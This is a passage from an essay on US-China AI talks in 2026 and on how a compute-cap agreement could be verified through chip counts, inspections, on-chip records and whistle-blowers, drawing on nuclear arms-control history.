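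On 20 November Bessent announced another result. In the interview that AsiaOne reports, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second description would allow a drone to choose its own target as long as a person had ordered the operation, which the first would not.

### How the two accounts differ

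The American and Chinese governments use different names for their new forum on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the September summit calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports the American claim that both leaders had agreed to use this name. But a Chinese State Council statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Apart from the name, the White House and State Council texts are almost identical.

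The accounts differ more over Shenzhen. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), the account by China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. It mentions no agreement about military AI and no minimum guardrails. Bessent could still be right, since governments often leave things out of such accounts and Xi's general statement is compatible with his. But only one side has publicly said that the two agreed on military AI. By 28 November neither had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

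Xi also wants international rules and called in July for shared technical standards, but Trump rejects such rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written in September that the dialogue must not drift towards "global governance". Supporting rules is less of a sacrifice for China than it may seem, because the country that is behind has more to gain from rules that slow the leader down.

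So far the talks have not limited anything either country is building. They resemble the 1963 hotline more than the test ban. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade is likely to take up much of that meeting.

### How governments could check an AI limit

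If the two countries agreed to cap the computing used to train any model, compliance would be easier to check than under a ban on "dangerous AI", because a cap limits the use of physical hardware.

Inspectors could begin by counting the chips. Manufacturers know how many they have sold, and each chip can carry a serial number. Each country would declare where its chips were, and inspectors would check a random sample. If 1 percent of the declared chips were missing, a check of 300 would find at least one gap with a probability of

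1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The sample can stay this small even if the country has a million chips. But this method would miss undeclared chips, such as those smuggled in or made in a secret factory.

The missing 1 percent of a million chips would be 10,000 chips. If they were H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed, a country could use them to perform about 3.4 × 10²³ operations a day. Training Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would take about four years. Training DeepSeek-V3.2, which scores almost as well on Epoch's index, would take about twelve days. A hidden cluster would be too small to lead the race, but it could soon repeat what the leaders had done a few months before. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved.

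Inspectors could also visit data centres. Satellites can find the large ones from their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and inspectors could confirm how many chips were inside. Checking what the chips were doing without exposing a company's code and data would be harder. START's inspectors had a similar problem and solved it with covers over the warheads. An AI equivalent might be a sealed computer, trusted by both sides, that reran a small part of the declared work and reported only whether the results matched. No rival states have tried this. Visits would also miss work a developer had split among many small sites.

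A third method is to have the chips keep records. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a copy of the weights they were training, so that inspectors could later compare it with the developer's account. A chip could also help prove its location by answering a signal from a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Most existing chips were not designed for this, and a government that owns a chip has plenty of time to tamper with it. Beijing already suspected Nvidia's H20 of having back doors, and would be even more suspicious of a chip meant to report on its user.

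Finally, insiders could report violations. Training a frontier model takes a large team, and an engineer who knows about a secret project can reveal it without special equipment. Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in 1944, later argued that citizens should have a legal right and duty to report violations of disarmament treaties. Whistle-blowers could also expose a new algorithm or a false declaration, which counting chips would not detect. But they would be safer in California than in China, so the United States would reveal more than it learned. They can also be very slow to come forward, as they were in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

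Used together, these methods would probably catch a large training run that broke the rules. They would be much worse at catching research into better algorithms, which needs fewer chips. They would be almost useless for checking the promise that Bessent described, because an army could require human approval during an inspection and remove that requirement the next day by changing the software.

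### Whether limits must wait for parity or a crisis

According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from this history that it is too early for limits on AI. They contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in restraint. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

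That argument is about vulnerability, not parity. When the Soviet Union signed the test ban in 1963, it was far behind in warheads but could already destroy American cities. Unequal countries have agreed to limits on other weapons too. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan fixed their battleship fleets at a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. Japan resented its share and left the system in the 1930s, so inequality seems to make an agreement fragile but not impossible.

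The United States and China are also closer in AI than the superpowers were in nuclear weapons in 1946 or 1963. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, although China has far fewer chips. Both countries are already vulnerable to a system that escapes control or helps terrorists, whichever country builds it. As in the formal model of a moratorium, leaders who feared such a disaster enough could have reason to stop even if one country was ahead. The main obstacle now is that the American president does not want limits, and parity would not necessarily change his mind.

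The evidence that crises lead to limits is also mixed. The Cuban Missile Crisis helped produce the test ban, but the Baruch Plan failed even after the greater shock of Hiroshima. The Korean War led to a much larger American arsenal. SALT followed years of negotiation, with no comparable crisis just before it. An AI disaster might frighten both governments into an agreement, or convince each that it had to get ahead of the other.

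The terms of a limit probably matter more. Capping each country's total chips at today's levels would preserve the American advantage, and Beijing would have good reason to treat the cap as another Baruch Plan. A ban on training runs well beyond any yet attempted would take nothing away from either country at first. It would be much like the hydrogen bomb test ban that could have come out of Fermi and Rabi's proposal in 1949, before anyone had the weapon. Such a ban would also get harder to agree on as the leading country approached the limit.

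Governments can do the technical work for an agreement before they are ready to sign one. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests, and by 1963 negotiators knew which tests they could ban without inspectors. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could serve a similar purpose for AI. Simple methods will be easiest to exchange. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of American help with nuclear safety in Russia and China. Ding found that complex safety technology was harder to share because engineers had to work closely together and each side risked exposing secrets.
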